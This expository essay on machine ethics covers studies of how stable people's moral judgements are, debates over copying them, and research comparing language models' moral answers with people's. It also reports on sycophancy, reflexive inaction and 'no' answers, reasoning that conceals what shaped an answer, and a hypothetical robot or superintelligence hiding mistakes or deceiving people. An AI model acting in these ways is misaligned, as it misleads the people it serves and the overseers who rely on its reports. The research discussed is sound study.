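
Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, 82 people signed up and 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

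For three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three pairs divided people. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. On pairs like this, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time, so a designer who asked each person only once would record that person's less usual answer about one time in seven.

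People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They were least consistent when the two patients seemed about equally deserving, based on weights estimated from their other choices with a statistical model.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person on different days agreed about 80 per cent of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement came from the modelling, since models of an imaginary person who never changed her method agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Even so, one person's judgements on different days seem to have been only a little more alike than the judgements of two different people.

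There were few participants, most were American, and none had a stake in the decision. But the smaller study found a similar though weaker pattern, and earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas found that 8 to 20 per cent of people reversed their answers when asked again.

### From how people judge to how a machine should act

Suppose people gave the same answer in any order, on any day and when it cost them something. A designer would still need a reason to copy them. Kim and colleagues, who want machines to follow principles written in a formal logic, raise the is-ought objection against systems that learn ethics from human judgements. It runs as follows:

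1. Evidence about how people judge consists of facts, such as the fact that most people would divert the train.
2. No valid argument leads from facts alone to a conclusion about how a person or machine ought to act.
3. Therefore, evidence about how people judge cannot by itself settle how a machine ought to act.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft soon shut it down. The fact that people wrote such messages did not mean that Tay ought to write them too.

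Philosophers disagree about how far the second premise holds, but supporters of imitation can accept it. They need to add a moral premise that connects the facts to the conclusion. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They agree that it would make the argument valid, but ask what could justify it.

The psychological evidence helps test such premises. Suppose a designer assumes that a machine ought to do whatever most experts say it should. In the disease problem, most philosophers reject the gamble when the outcomes are described as people being saved and accept it when they are described as people dying. The outcomes are identical, so the machine would have contradictory instructions. Supporters of imitation therefore need a better premise, and they have at least three to choose from.

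### Judgements as evidence

People's moral judgements might be evidence for moral principles without making them true, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of a room's warmth but doesn't cause it. On this view, a designer should look for the principles that best explain people's judgements, and the machine should follow those principles even when they conflict with a judgement most people share.

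Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that even philosophers' judgements may be too unstable to ground a theory securely. This is a good reason to distrust a single rating of the switch case, but people who wavered over contested kidney patients hardly ever wavered over the clear ones. A designer could present each case in different orders, in different wordings and on different days, and keep only the judgements that stay the same. She should ask patients and carers as well as ethicists, because the ethicists were no steadier and the others may know more about being cared for.

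This would leave her with good evidence about easy cases but little about hard ones. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, and people change their answers on those cases.

Stable judgements can also be wrong. If every thermometer from one factory reads two degrees too high, comparing them with each other will not reveal the error, but testing them in boiling water will. Ethics has no comparable independent test. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) imagine a "moral microscope", a machine that detects objective moral facts. Even if such facts exist, people could check the machine's answers only against their other values, principles and judgements about cases.

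Disagreement across cultures weakens moral judgements as evidence on the disputed points, but it does not discredit the judgements that cultures share. Agreement between societies with different histories is better evidence than agreement within one society, because different societies are less likely to share a prejudice. But this reply is of little use to someone who thinks there are no moral facts, since judgements would then have nothing to be evidence of. Frank and Klincewicz say that such a person can only expect a machine to do whatever people do when they form moral judgements.

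### Biases as shortcuts

Some apparent errors may be sensible for people with limited time and information, an idea that resource-rational contractualism also relies on. One candidate is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A nurse who thinks an unprescribed drug might help a patient is probably right to be strongly reluctant to give it, because she may be mistaken. The same reluctance would be a fault if she knew exactly what the drug would do.

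People's choices moved closer to an even split when they had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. This counts against a sensible explanation for the effect of wording, suggested by David Mandel and discussed by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" as meaning that at least 400 will die. That would give them good reason to choose differently, but they should then react to the same words in the same way whenever they read them.

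The order effect could be a kind of learning in people who were new to the cases. Someone who rates the switch case first has not yet thought about the man on the bridge, and might want to change her rating once she has. Learning is a poor explanation for the effect in philosophers, because most of them already knew the trolley problem, and those who knew it were just as sensitive to order.

Changing an answer about who should get a kidney may also be reasonable. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people are indifferent between two patients with similar claims, so they choose different patients on different days. The choice still matters to the patients, however. If their claims are equal, a hospital could hold a lottery, which would be fairer than copying a choice that depends on someone's mood.

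This reply rests on the moral premise that a machine ought to use whatever methods work well for an agent with its limits. A designer who accepts it should study experienced people doing the actual job, including decisions they make in a hurry, and record what happens afterwards. This would be more useful than collecting answers to imaginary cases. She should then copy a shortcut only if the machine shares the limitation that makes it useful. For example, skipping a patient's records is easier to justify for a nurse running between beds than for a robot that can check them in a second.

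This view makes cultural differences easier to explain, because different shortcuts suit different conditions. Relying on relatives to speak for a patient may work well where families live together and badly where they seldom meet. But a designer cannot tell whether a shortcut works without deciding what counts as a good result. Communities may disagree about that too, if one cares most about a patient's independence and another about her place in the family.

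### Copying how people correct themselves

A third reply is that machines should copy how people correct their judgements, not the judgements themselves. Designers would then aim for reflective equilibrium, which the Andersons' method resembles.

Suppose a family believes that a care robot should never deceive a patient. The patient is a confused widower who keeps asking for his wife, and every time someone tells him she is dead, he grieves as if for the first time. The family thinks it is acceptable for the robot to say that she is not at home. They have to give up this judgement or change their principle, perhaps to forbid only deception that takes a decision away from him. The new principle would forbid hiding his pills in jam, so if they think the robot should sometimes do that, they will have to revise their views again.

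In the *wide* version of the method, associated with John Rawls, people also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts. For example, the family might learn that distracting the widower with photographs works as well as the lie.

The moral premise here is that a machine ought to act on the views people would hold after correcting their mistakes. This is more plausible than the premise that it ought to act on their first answers, which people already treat as fallible. It also fits better with copying how people reason than with copying their answers, because a machine that reasoned the same way could reach a conclusion nobody had reached before.

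But people may not be very good at correcting themselves. In the park study, they argued for whatever opinion appeared on the page, and the order of the cases affected philosophers who stopped to reflect as much as those who did not. If reflection mostly supplies reasons for what someone already thinks, it could make a prejudice more consistent without removing it. A carer who neglects foreign patients, for example, might make his principles fit his judgements perfectly and still neglect those patients.

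These experiments were not a full test, though, because participants reflected briefly and alone, and nobody argued with them. People often change their minds over weeks, after someone they have treated badly complains. A designer who wants to copy this process should collect records of people changing their minds, including the original judgement, the objection, the revised judgement and whether it lasted. The records should cover people who disagree with one another and people whom a mistake would harm. The Moral Machine collected a huge number of answers, but a short session on a website is poorly suited to recording such changes.

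She must also decide who makes the final revision. A machine can find conflicts people have missed, but if it resolves them by itself, it may discard a judgement they would have kept. The family might want the robot to tell them that its rule about deception conflicts with what they said about the pills, and to wait for their answer.

Cultural disagreement is the most serious problem for this reply. Two communities could each reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree about whether a frail mother or her children should decide where she lives. The method would then give a designer no single answer to install everywhere. The designer could let robots follow local views within limits, but would have to justify those limits, especially if the local view gave the mother no say. A designer therefore cannot expect one set of corrected judgements to suit every home, though correction may still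 help within a home, and the two communities may still learn from each other.

### Findings that would change minds

Researchers could repeat the order experiment and give people more chances to correct themselves. They would show two groups the switch and footbridge cases in different orders, let them revise both ratings, present them with objections and invite them back a month later. If the groups came to agree, people who want to copy human self-correction would have much better evidence that it works. If order still made a large difference, advocates of copying it would have to explain why a machine should adopt conclusions that depend on which case someone read first.

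Agreement in stated judgements would not show that the method makes anyone ethically reliable. A follow-up could test whether people's revised judgements predict what they do when acting well is against their own interests, such as when they should report their own mistake. If they did not, the case for also copying human motives and habits would be weaker, since these would not have made people act on their own best judgements.

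Critics who think human judgement is too biased to be useful should reconsider if people from different cultures started with different answers but repeatedly corrected themselves towards the same ones. They should also reconsider if machines that learned from such corrections treated patients better in unfamiliar situations than machines given only principles. Patients and carers would have to judge the treatment without knowing which machine was which.

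Kim and colleagues could accept all these results and still ask why a machine ought to act on corrected human judgements. No experiment can settle that, because any answer needs a moral premise. But they also have to explain why a machine ought to act on the principles they would use instead, and one way to do so is to show that those principles survive the same process of correction.

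## Do language models judge as people do?

Few records exist of people correcting their moral judgements over time, so language models have learned mostly from unrevised judgements. These models are now the most widely used machines that imitate how people talk about morality. People ask them whether to report a colleague or how to tell a brother he is not invited to a wedding, and the replies often sound like a sensible friend's.

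### How a language model learns moral talk

Developers first train a model to predict text. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word the writer used. After "He spent his sister's savings without asking, and she felt", the word "betrayed" is much more likely than "grateful". A model that predicts millions of such sentences well has learned a great deal about what people condemn and how they argue about it, although nobody has given it a moral rule.

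At this stage the model will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one, so developers train it further. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to score answers so that its scores predict these choices, usually with the formula

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Kim and colleagues used the same curve to predict when people would tell a car to swerve. Developers then adjust the language model until it produces high-scoring answers more often. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes a side effect called *sycophancy*: because raters like to hear their own beliefs confirmed, the training can favour agreeable answers over true ones.

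Developers can also replace some of the raters with a model that applies written principles. The model compares two answers against a principle, such as one about honesty, and its judgments become training data. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's public texts, describes "moral compression", in which a company turns people's varied moral vocabularies and disagreements into a portable principle, label or score. Training needs something like this because a program cannot use an unresolved argument to rank two answers.

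Language models are trained to imitate people's answers. A model learns from prediction to write what people write, and from ratings to write what people approve of. These may differ, since someone who writes harsh letters may still prefer to receive tactful ones. Justifications are text too, so a model learns to produce them in the same way as verdicts. Training doesn't require the model to reach a verdict by the steps a person would use. It might do so anyway if those steps helped it predict what people write, but only experiments could show that it had.

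### Delphi

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online a model called Delphi, trained on about 1.7 million judgements that ordinary people had made about everyday situations. Visitors typed in an act and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". They soon found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it would make everybody happy.

Critics including the computer scientist Zeerak Talat objected that Delphi presented the average opinion of paid online workers as a moral verdict, again moving from *is* to *ought*. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that Delphi's answers fitted liberal Western views, which put autonomy ahead of community and divinity. By the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the Delphi research in 2025, general-purpose assistants were answering the same sort of question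 at much greater length.

### Performance and competence

Many members of the public like an AI's moral reasoning better than a human's, according to recent studies that the philosopher Joshua May described to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Some preferred it to that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. May is one of 11 researchers, led by Julia Haas, who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that such findings do not show that an AI has moral expertise. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

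The distinction between competence and performance comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it on a particular occasion. Competence in this sense requires less than moral agency does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models do not qualify if we reserve the term for agents who have motives, bear responsibility and care about others.

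Haas and colleagues want to test for competence because they think it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam may get the same mark on it as one who understands the subject, but a teacher would expect only the student who understands the subject to do well on a new exam.

Language models are trained on nearly all the existing tests of moral judgment. The runaway-train cases appear many times in their training data, along with decades of commentary, so a good answer may only reproduce what somebody else wrote. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. They propose testing models with questions that cannot have been in the training data, including some that resemble familiar cases in misleading ways. UAB Reporter mentions one from the paper that involves artificial insemination and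 a father who is also a half-brother.

A pair of test cases on that theme could involve an infertile husband whose father offers to donate sperm so that the couple can have a child. The boy would be both the husband's half-brother and the son he raises. In one version, the husband, his wife and his father discuss the plan and all agree. In the other, the two men tell the wife that the donor is a stranger.

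Human writing contains many condemnations of incest but very few discussions of this arrangement. A model that relied on the resemblance to incest might condemn both versions, although nobody in either has sex with a relative. If it responded to the relevant reasons instead, it would object far more strongly to the second, because the wife has not consented to this donor. An evaluator could then move the appointment from Monday to Tuesday, which should not change the model's judgment.

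One correct pair would prove little, so Haas and colleagues propose varying many such details, some relevant and some not. They would also vary the wording and format of each question, because models are *brittle*. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Many philosophers also changed their choice when "saved" became "die", so brittleness alone does not distinguish models from people. It is more informative to compare how much an answer changes when a relevant detail is varied with how much it changes when an irrelevant one is.

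The evaluator still needs to know which details are relevant, and cultures differ about that. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this problem, and suggest that researchers may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes other attempts to measure competence, including one by Kilov and colleagues, who compare models with ethicists on how well they identify, weigh and combine the relevant features of a case. The paper itself proposes structural conditions that need no human baseline, which avoids assuming that the ethicists are competent.

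May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. On his own account, though, nobody yet has the tests that would show it.

### A preference for doing nothing

Several researchers have compared models with people directly. For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans.

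When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. This is weak evidence of how a model would behave if acting well required a sacrifice, because a model loses nothing when it recommends giving money away. When a moral rule conflicted with a cost-benefit calculation, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people and usually favoured inaction.

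The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports another bias, found in a second study with 490 human participants. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer no in moral dilemmas, however the question was phrased, while people showed no such tendency. The models' advice could therefore depend on the phrasing. Suppose a doctor could protect somebody by revealing a patient's secret. Anyone with a settled view would give opposite answers to "Should she tell?" and "Should she keep quiet?", but a model with this bias might answer no to both.

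PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted when the researchers used more naturalistic dilemmas.

The omission bias has a possible defence. When a model has only a few lines of text about a situation, there is some reason for caution in recommending a drastic step, as there is when a nurse is unsure what a drug will do. This defence doesn't apply to the bias towards "no", because the two questions about the doctor describe the same options.

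Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that it was the likely source of the biases. If so, the models did not simply inherit omission bias from human writing. People may avoid acting because they fear blame or distrust their own forecasts, whereas a model may do so because its training rewarded cautious-sounding answers. A designer who saw only that both favoured inaction could easily mistake the model's bias for a copy of the human one.

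### Choosing between patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models the choices between kidney patients that earlier researchers had given people. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the first experiment, each model judged each of 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants.

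When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed with people less about dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer.

Another experiment used eight patients, each either 30 or 70 years old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants and all the models ranked the same two patients at the top and the same two at the bottom. But people generally gave age more weight than drinking, and many models did the reverse. People also made exceptions, sometimes passing over a young patient who drank frequently and was in remission from cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the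 less frequent drinker.

A model can agree with people most of the time while having different priorities. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a woman gives a patient 3 points for being young and 2 for drinking little, and a model gives 2 and 3. The two traits produce four kinds of patient, which can be paired in six ways. The woman and the model agree on five of the pairs. They disagree only when a young heavy drinker competes with an old light drinker, where she favours the young patient and the model favours the old one. An evaluator who looked only at the 83 per cent agreement rate would not notice that the model had reversed her priorities.

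The same thing seems to happen with real cases. Dickerson and colleagues tested models on the pairs of patients from the research on repeated kidney decisions. Some pairs had clear answers, and others divided people. The models matched people on the clear pairs, but on several of the contested ones, most models preferred the patient whom most people had turned down. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours he would work, and less to time on the waiting list.

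Dickerson and colleagues regard these as stable differences in how models resolve moral conflict, but some of their own checks count against this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they answered all the questions in one conversation, and age first when they answered each separately. Asking the questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43 per cent of the pairs in the first experiment, though it never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of the models may therefore have had no settled priorities to compare with people's.

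### Coin flips and disagreement

Many people would rather not choose which of two dying patients gets a kidney. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it in all kinds of cases and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

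People may choose a coin flip because two claims seem equal or because they want to avoid responsibility. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University news report, Hosseini suggests that people often express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". A hospital might want a machine to recognise that two patients have equal claims without wanting it to copy people's reluctance to decide.

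Answers also varied more among people than within any one model. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, about 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority. The figure for the eight models in this comparison ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent.

Dickerson and colleagues compare a crowd of people with one model answering repeatedly because a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so that system's tendencies would affect every patient. The comparison may seem unfair, since a single person would mostly repeat herself too, but they reply that they are not treating the model as a population.

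Training for accuracy encourages this lack of variety. If 83 per cent of people favour one patient, a program that always picks her will match a randomly chosen person 83 per cent of the time. A program that reproduces the split by randomly picking her 83 per cent of the time will match only about 72 per cent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²).

It would be more useful for the machine to report that about one person in six would choose differently, and why, than to vary its answers at random, which would benefit no patient. Dickerson and colleagues similarly advise offering several plausible recommendations, with an estimate of how common each one is.

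They also trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 per cent correct to 77. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions and was trained only on these decisions, scored 78. As in the research on cutting in line, a program with no knowledge of morality predicted people's answers as well as a more sophisticated one.

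The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models' input did not identify the person whose decision they were predicting.

### What is reasonable?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared the answers of 26 models from six developers with those of 500 people recruited online. The 25 questions were about quantities that might matter in a legal case, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can stay at home alone, or how many inappropriate remarks a colleague can make before somebody should report them. About half the people said what would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. Each model said what would be reasonable,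 answering each question 20 times.

Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, such as a speed limit, from a *standard*, such as reasonable care, which takes judgement to apply. Patel and colleagues chose questions about reasonableness because a model should not be able to look up the answers.

They conclude that the models generally track human judgement. On two of the 25 questions, about building delays and inappropriate remarks, they found no significant difference of any kind. On the other questions, some of the differences were large.

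| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
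| Time an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no average answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to accept when the two differ ninefold on how long the government may lock someone up. They do say the models seem to favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for this.

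The models may instead have taken the figure of 90 days from a statute, since United States law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order. Similarly, almost every model said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, and California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable. Some answers to the questions probably appeared in the training data, though Patel and colleagues think this unlikely. The models may therefore have recalled a rule when the question called for judgement, which is a mild form of the facsimile problem.

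The models' answers were also more alike than people's on most questions. Patel and colleagues measured how far a typical answer lay from the middle one. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, that distance was 75 dollars among people and zero among the models, most of which said 50 dollars. Of the 22 questions for which they list this measure, the models were closer together on 13, people on five, and the two were level on four. Detention was one of those five, with a typical distance of 60 days among the models and eight among people.

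The similarity between models from rival companies is more striking than one model repeating itself. Patel and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers use overlapping web text, similar designs and similar further training. Consulting a second model may therefore add little, and even 12 models might all answer 24 hours, whereas 12 jurors can draw on different experiences of landlords.

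The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of everyone else, but the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions, so this survey gives little reason to think that the models' answers represent the views of one group.

Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without reasoning, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to considered judgements. All the models in their study and the kidney study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released many newer ones. A hospital or court should repeat such tests on whichever model it plans to use.

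### Telling human and machine judgements apart

Numbers and choices between patients don't show how well language models explain themselves, which is what people notice most about them. *A moral Turing test* collected verdicts and written justifications from 30 people and two early OpenAI models, both versions of GPT-3.5. The scenarios included the runaway-train cases. Another 153 people then read the responses and said whether each came from a person or an AI.

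As people are known to do, the models approved of a sacrifice less readily when the person making the decision had to carry it out directly and personally. Models trained on text about the footbridge case could reproduce this pattern without any aversion to pushing people.

Dickerson and colleagues describe a similar 2024 study by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, which found that people can use linguistic cues to recognise moral reasoning by an AI, and may discount a decision if they believe an AI made it. A machine fails the Moral Turing Test if people can recognise it, but if they recognise it by its prose style, they have learned nothing about its morals. A model that passes may likewise have learned only to write as people do.

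### Reasons that come afterwards

People's explanations are not always a good guide to their judgements either. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and then look for reasons to support it. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people who heard the story said this was wrong because it risked birth defects or distress. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many still said it was wrong and searched for another reason.

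Critics later replied that some of these people did not believe that no harm would follow, so their reasons were sincere. But the people in the park who defended opinions they had never expressed could not have been reporting how they reached those opinions.

Language models also give reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

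In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its internal components estimated the total while others worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned this explanation separately from the method it used.

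The resemblance to Haidt's lawyer is real, but its causes may be quite different. Haidt's subjects had a strong reaction and defended it. The model that explained how it added numbers had no position to defend, and gave the explanation that people usually give. On moral questions, the explanations it learned from must include many that people invented after making up their minds.

The order of judgement and reasoning can also differ. On Haidt's account, people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it bases each new word on the text so far, so the reasoning can help to determine the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish written reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. They found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when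 a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps.

None of these experiments tested moral judgement, but they suggest that a model's written moral reasoning deserves the least trust when the model could reach its verdict without it. A model can condemn theft without working through any steps, so whatever reasoning it writes may have no effect on the verdict. Working out what would happen if everyone with a certain complaint went to the front of a hospital queue takes several steps, so the written reasoning is more likely to affect the answer.

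Haidt thought that other people's objections often change our minds even when our own reasoning does not. Objections can change a model's answer too, but sycophancy makes this hard to interpret, since a model that accepts a good objection may accept a bad one just as easily. People also yield to social pressure, but they may later have to stand by reasons they gave in front of colleagues. A model that doesn't remember earlier conversations has no such commitments to keep.

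Researchers can change a case and run a model again from exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. Suppose a model's stated reason for choosing one patient over another is that the first has two children. Researchers can give the other patient two children as well and rerun the model. If it still chooses the first patient every time, either another reason was sufficient or the children had no effect on the choice, and further changes to the case can help show which.

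## Would human-like motives make an AI system safer?

A care robot that has given the wrong dose may judge that it ought to report the mistake, give good reasons for doing so, and then say nothing. People do this too. A nurse who does report her mistake may do so because she feels guilty, wants her patient to recover, or can't bear to think of herself as a liar. A machine could make the same judgment without having any of these motives, and their absence would matter more as machines became powerful enough to get their own way.

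Researchers in *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want, have argued about this question most. Many of them are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn to do almost anything a person can, or *superintelligence*, which would far surpass people.

### People as evidence

One old exercise in alignment research is to design a machine that wants as many diamonds as possible. The difficulty is making it care about actual diamonds and not the readings of its diamond detector. Some researchers tackled the problem with idealised mathematical agents. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope pointed out that some people care about diamonds. These people knew nothing about diamonds when they were born, so some chain of causes must have led them to care. Nobody can be sure that any such chain exists for the mathematical agents.

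The same reasoning applies to kindness. Some people care about much less powerful beings, such as infants and farm animals, and something must have made them care. Wallach and colleagues called human cognition the only available model of moral decision-making, but they were describing how a mature mind decides. Turner and Pope want to know how a mind comes to value anything. They also expect the way the first AGIs form values to resemble human learning more than it resembles the mathematics.

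A common objection is that evolution made the human mind such a jumble that engineers could learn little from it. Turner and Pope think the evidence for this is surprisingly weak. A more worrying objection is that people behave well towards one another largely because they have similar amounts of power, and that most people treat animals much worse. One reply is that engineers need to understand only the exceptions, such as someone who gives up meat for the animals' sake. But engineers would also have to know whether she would still care about animals if she became a million times more powerful. Engineers who learned from birds could test their wings on small gliders, where a failure did little damage, but those who build a superintelligence might not get a second attempt if it turns out not to care about people.

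### Writing social instincts into a machine

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has spent years trying to trace part of the chain of causes behind human motives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem starts almost blank and learns from experience, somewhat as a neural network does. A steering subsystem, mostly hardwired, sets goals and sends the rewards that shape the learning. In the 2026 preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes traces compassion, spite and the sense of justice to innate reactions in the steering subsystem.

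*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* assumes that somebody may one day build an AGI that learns as the brain does. Its programmers would have to supply the steering part by writing a *reward function*, the code that determines what the machine finds rewarding. The paper suggests working out which innate drives lead people to behave altruistically, editing them, and installing the edited drives in the machine. The designers would trust the machine because they understood the process that produced its goals, even though they had not specified those goals.

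This proposal imitates architecture, but more selectively than LIDA, which would reproduce both the urge to copy software and the conscience that objects to it. Byrnes would presumably remove rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. His later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes four drives, two of which he would keep.

| Drive | What the person finds rewarding | What it leads to | In the machine? |
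|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend is happy | Compassion | Keep |
| Approval Reward | A friend thinks well of her | Pride, following norms, seeking status | Keep |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy is suffering | Spite | Leave out |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy is upset with her | Picking fights | Leave out |

Byrnes also explains why a good upbringing would not be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of these attempts ended in serious injuries. A child responds to affection and correction because she already has drives that make her care about them. A machine without such drives would learn what the people raising it wanted but have no reason to want it too.

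A powerful machine motivated only by sympathy would be dangerous. It might strap everybody to a table and give them heroin to make them feel good. A desire for approval should restrain it, because people who want others to think well of them usually come to respect others' wishes and take pride in being decent. But Byrnes thinks a machine that wants approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, since how it comes across affects what the listener does next.

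Byrnes hopes to avoid this by having pride grow out of the machine's own likes and dislikes. One man learns about wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Another loves drinking wine, comes to admire experts, and then wants to be one. Like the second man, a machine that hated being confused might come to take pride in discovering the truth and telling people, even those who would rather not hear it. Byrnes would have such a machine advise humanity about the dangers of superintelligence. This is his favourite plan, though he says "I hate it and expect it to fail" and thinks the alternatives are worse.

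Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and the account of the brain behind it is rough and may be revised by neuroscientists. The account also does not describe today's language models, whose behaviour comes mainly from human writing and further training. It is useful for now because, unlike the general advice to build a caring robot, it identifies particular drives and raises the question of what each would do in a machine.

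Leaving spite out of an AI system might make it worse at understanding people. According to Byrnes, people understand one another partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, so a machine that had never felt resentment might misread a resentful patient. He thinks designers might need to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise it. Some good and bad drives might also be impossible to separate.

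### When nobody can object

A carer who looks after a patient's savings may leave them untouched because she fears the police, because she would be ashamed if her family found out, or because she would not steal even in secret. As long as somebody might check the accounts, we can't tell which from her conduct. Nearly everything we know about human decency comes from people who lived under some such check. A reader commenting on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* takes the saying that power corrupts as a hint that human social behaviour is not very stable when people become more capable. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that AI systems already act without the social norms and institutions that constrain people.

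Byrnes presents this dispute as a conversation with himself. His pessimistic side says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would detect, so this thought would not restrain it. If it still wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it.

Byrnes's optimistic side replies that people also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash the character. Byrnes does not mind annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right, so fear of disapproval cannot be the whole reason for his honesty. He concludes that some motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine's designers set it up in the right way. This is reasonable, though his evidence is mostly introspection, and he has never had such power.

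An AI with human-like sympathy might also feel it for the wrong things. Byrnes thinks that faces, voices and ways of moving trigger sympathy in people. A care robot with the same triggers might overlook a patient whose face was paralysed and attend to her doll instead. People also turn away from suffering because sympathising with it hurts, and a robot that found a patient's pain unpleasant could learn to avoid the patient.

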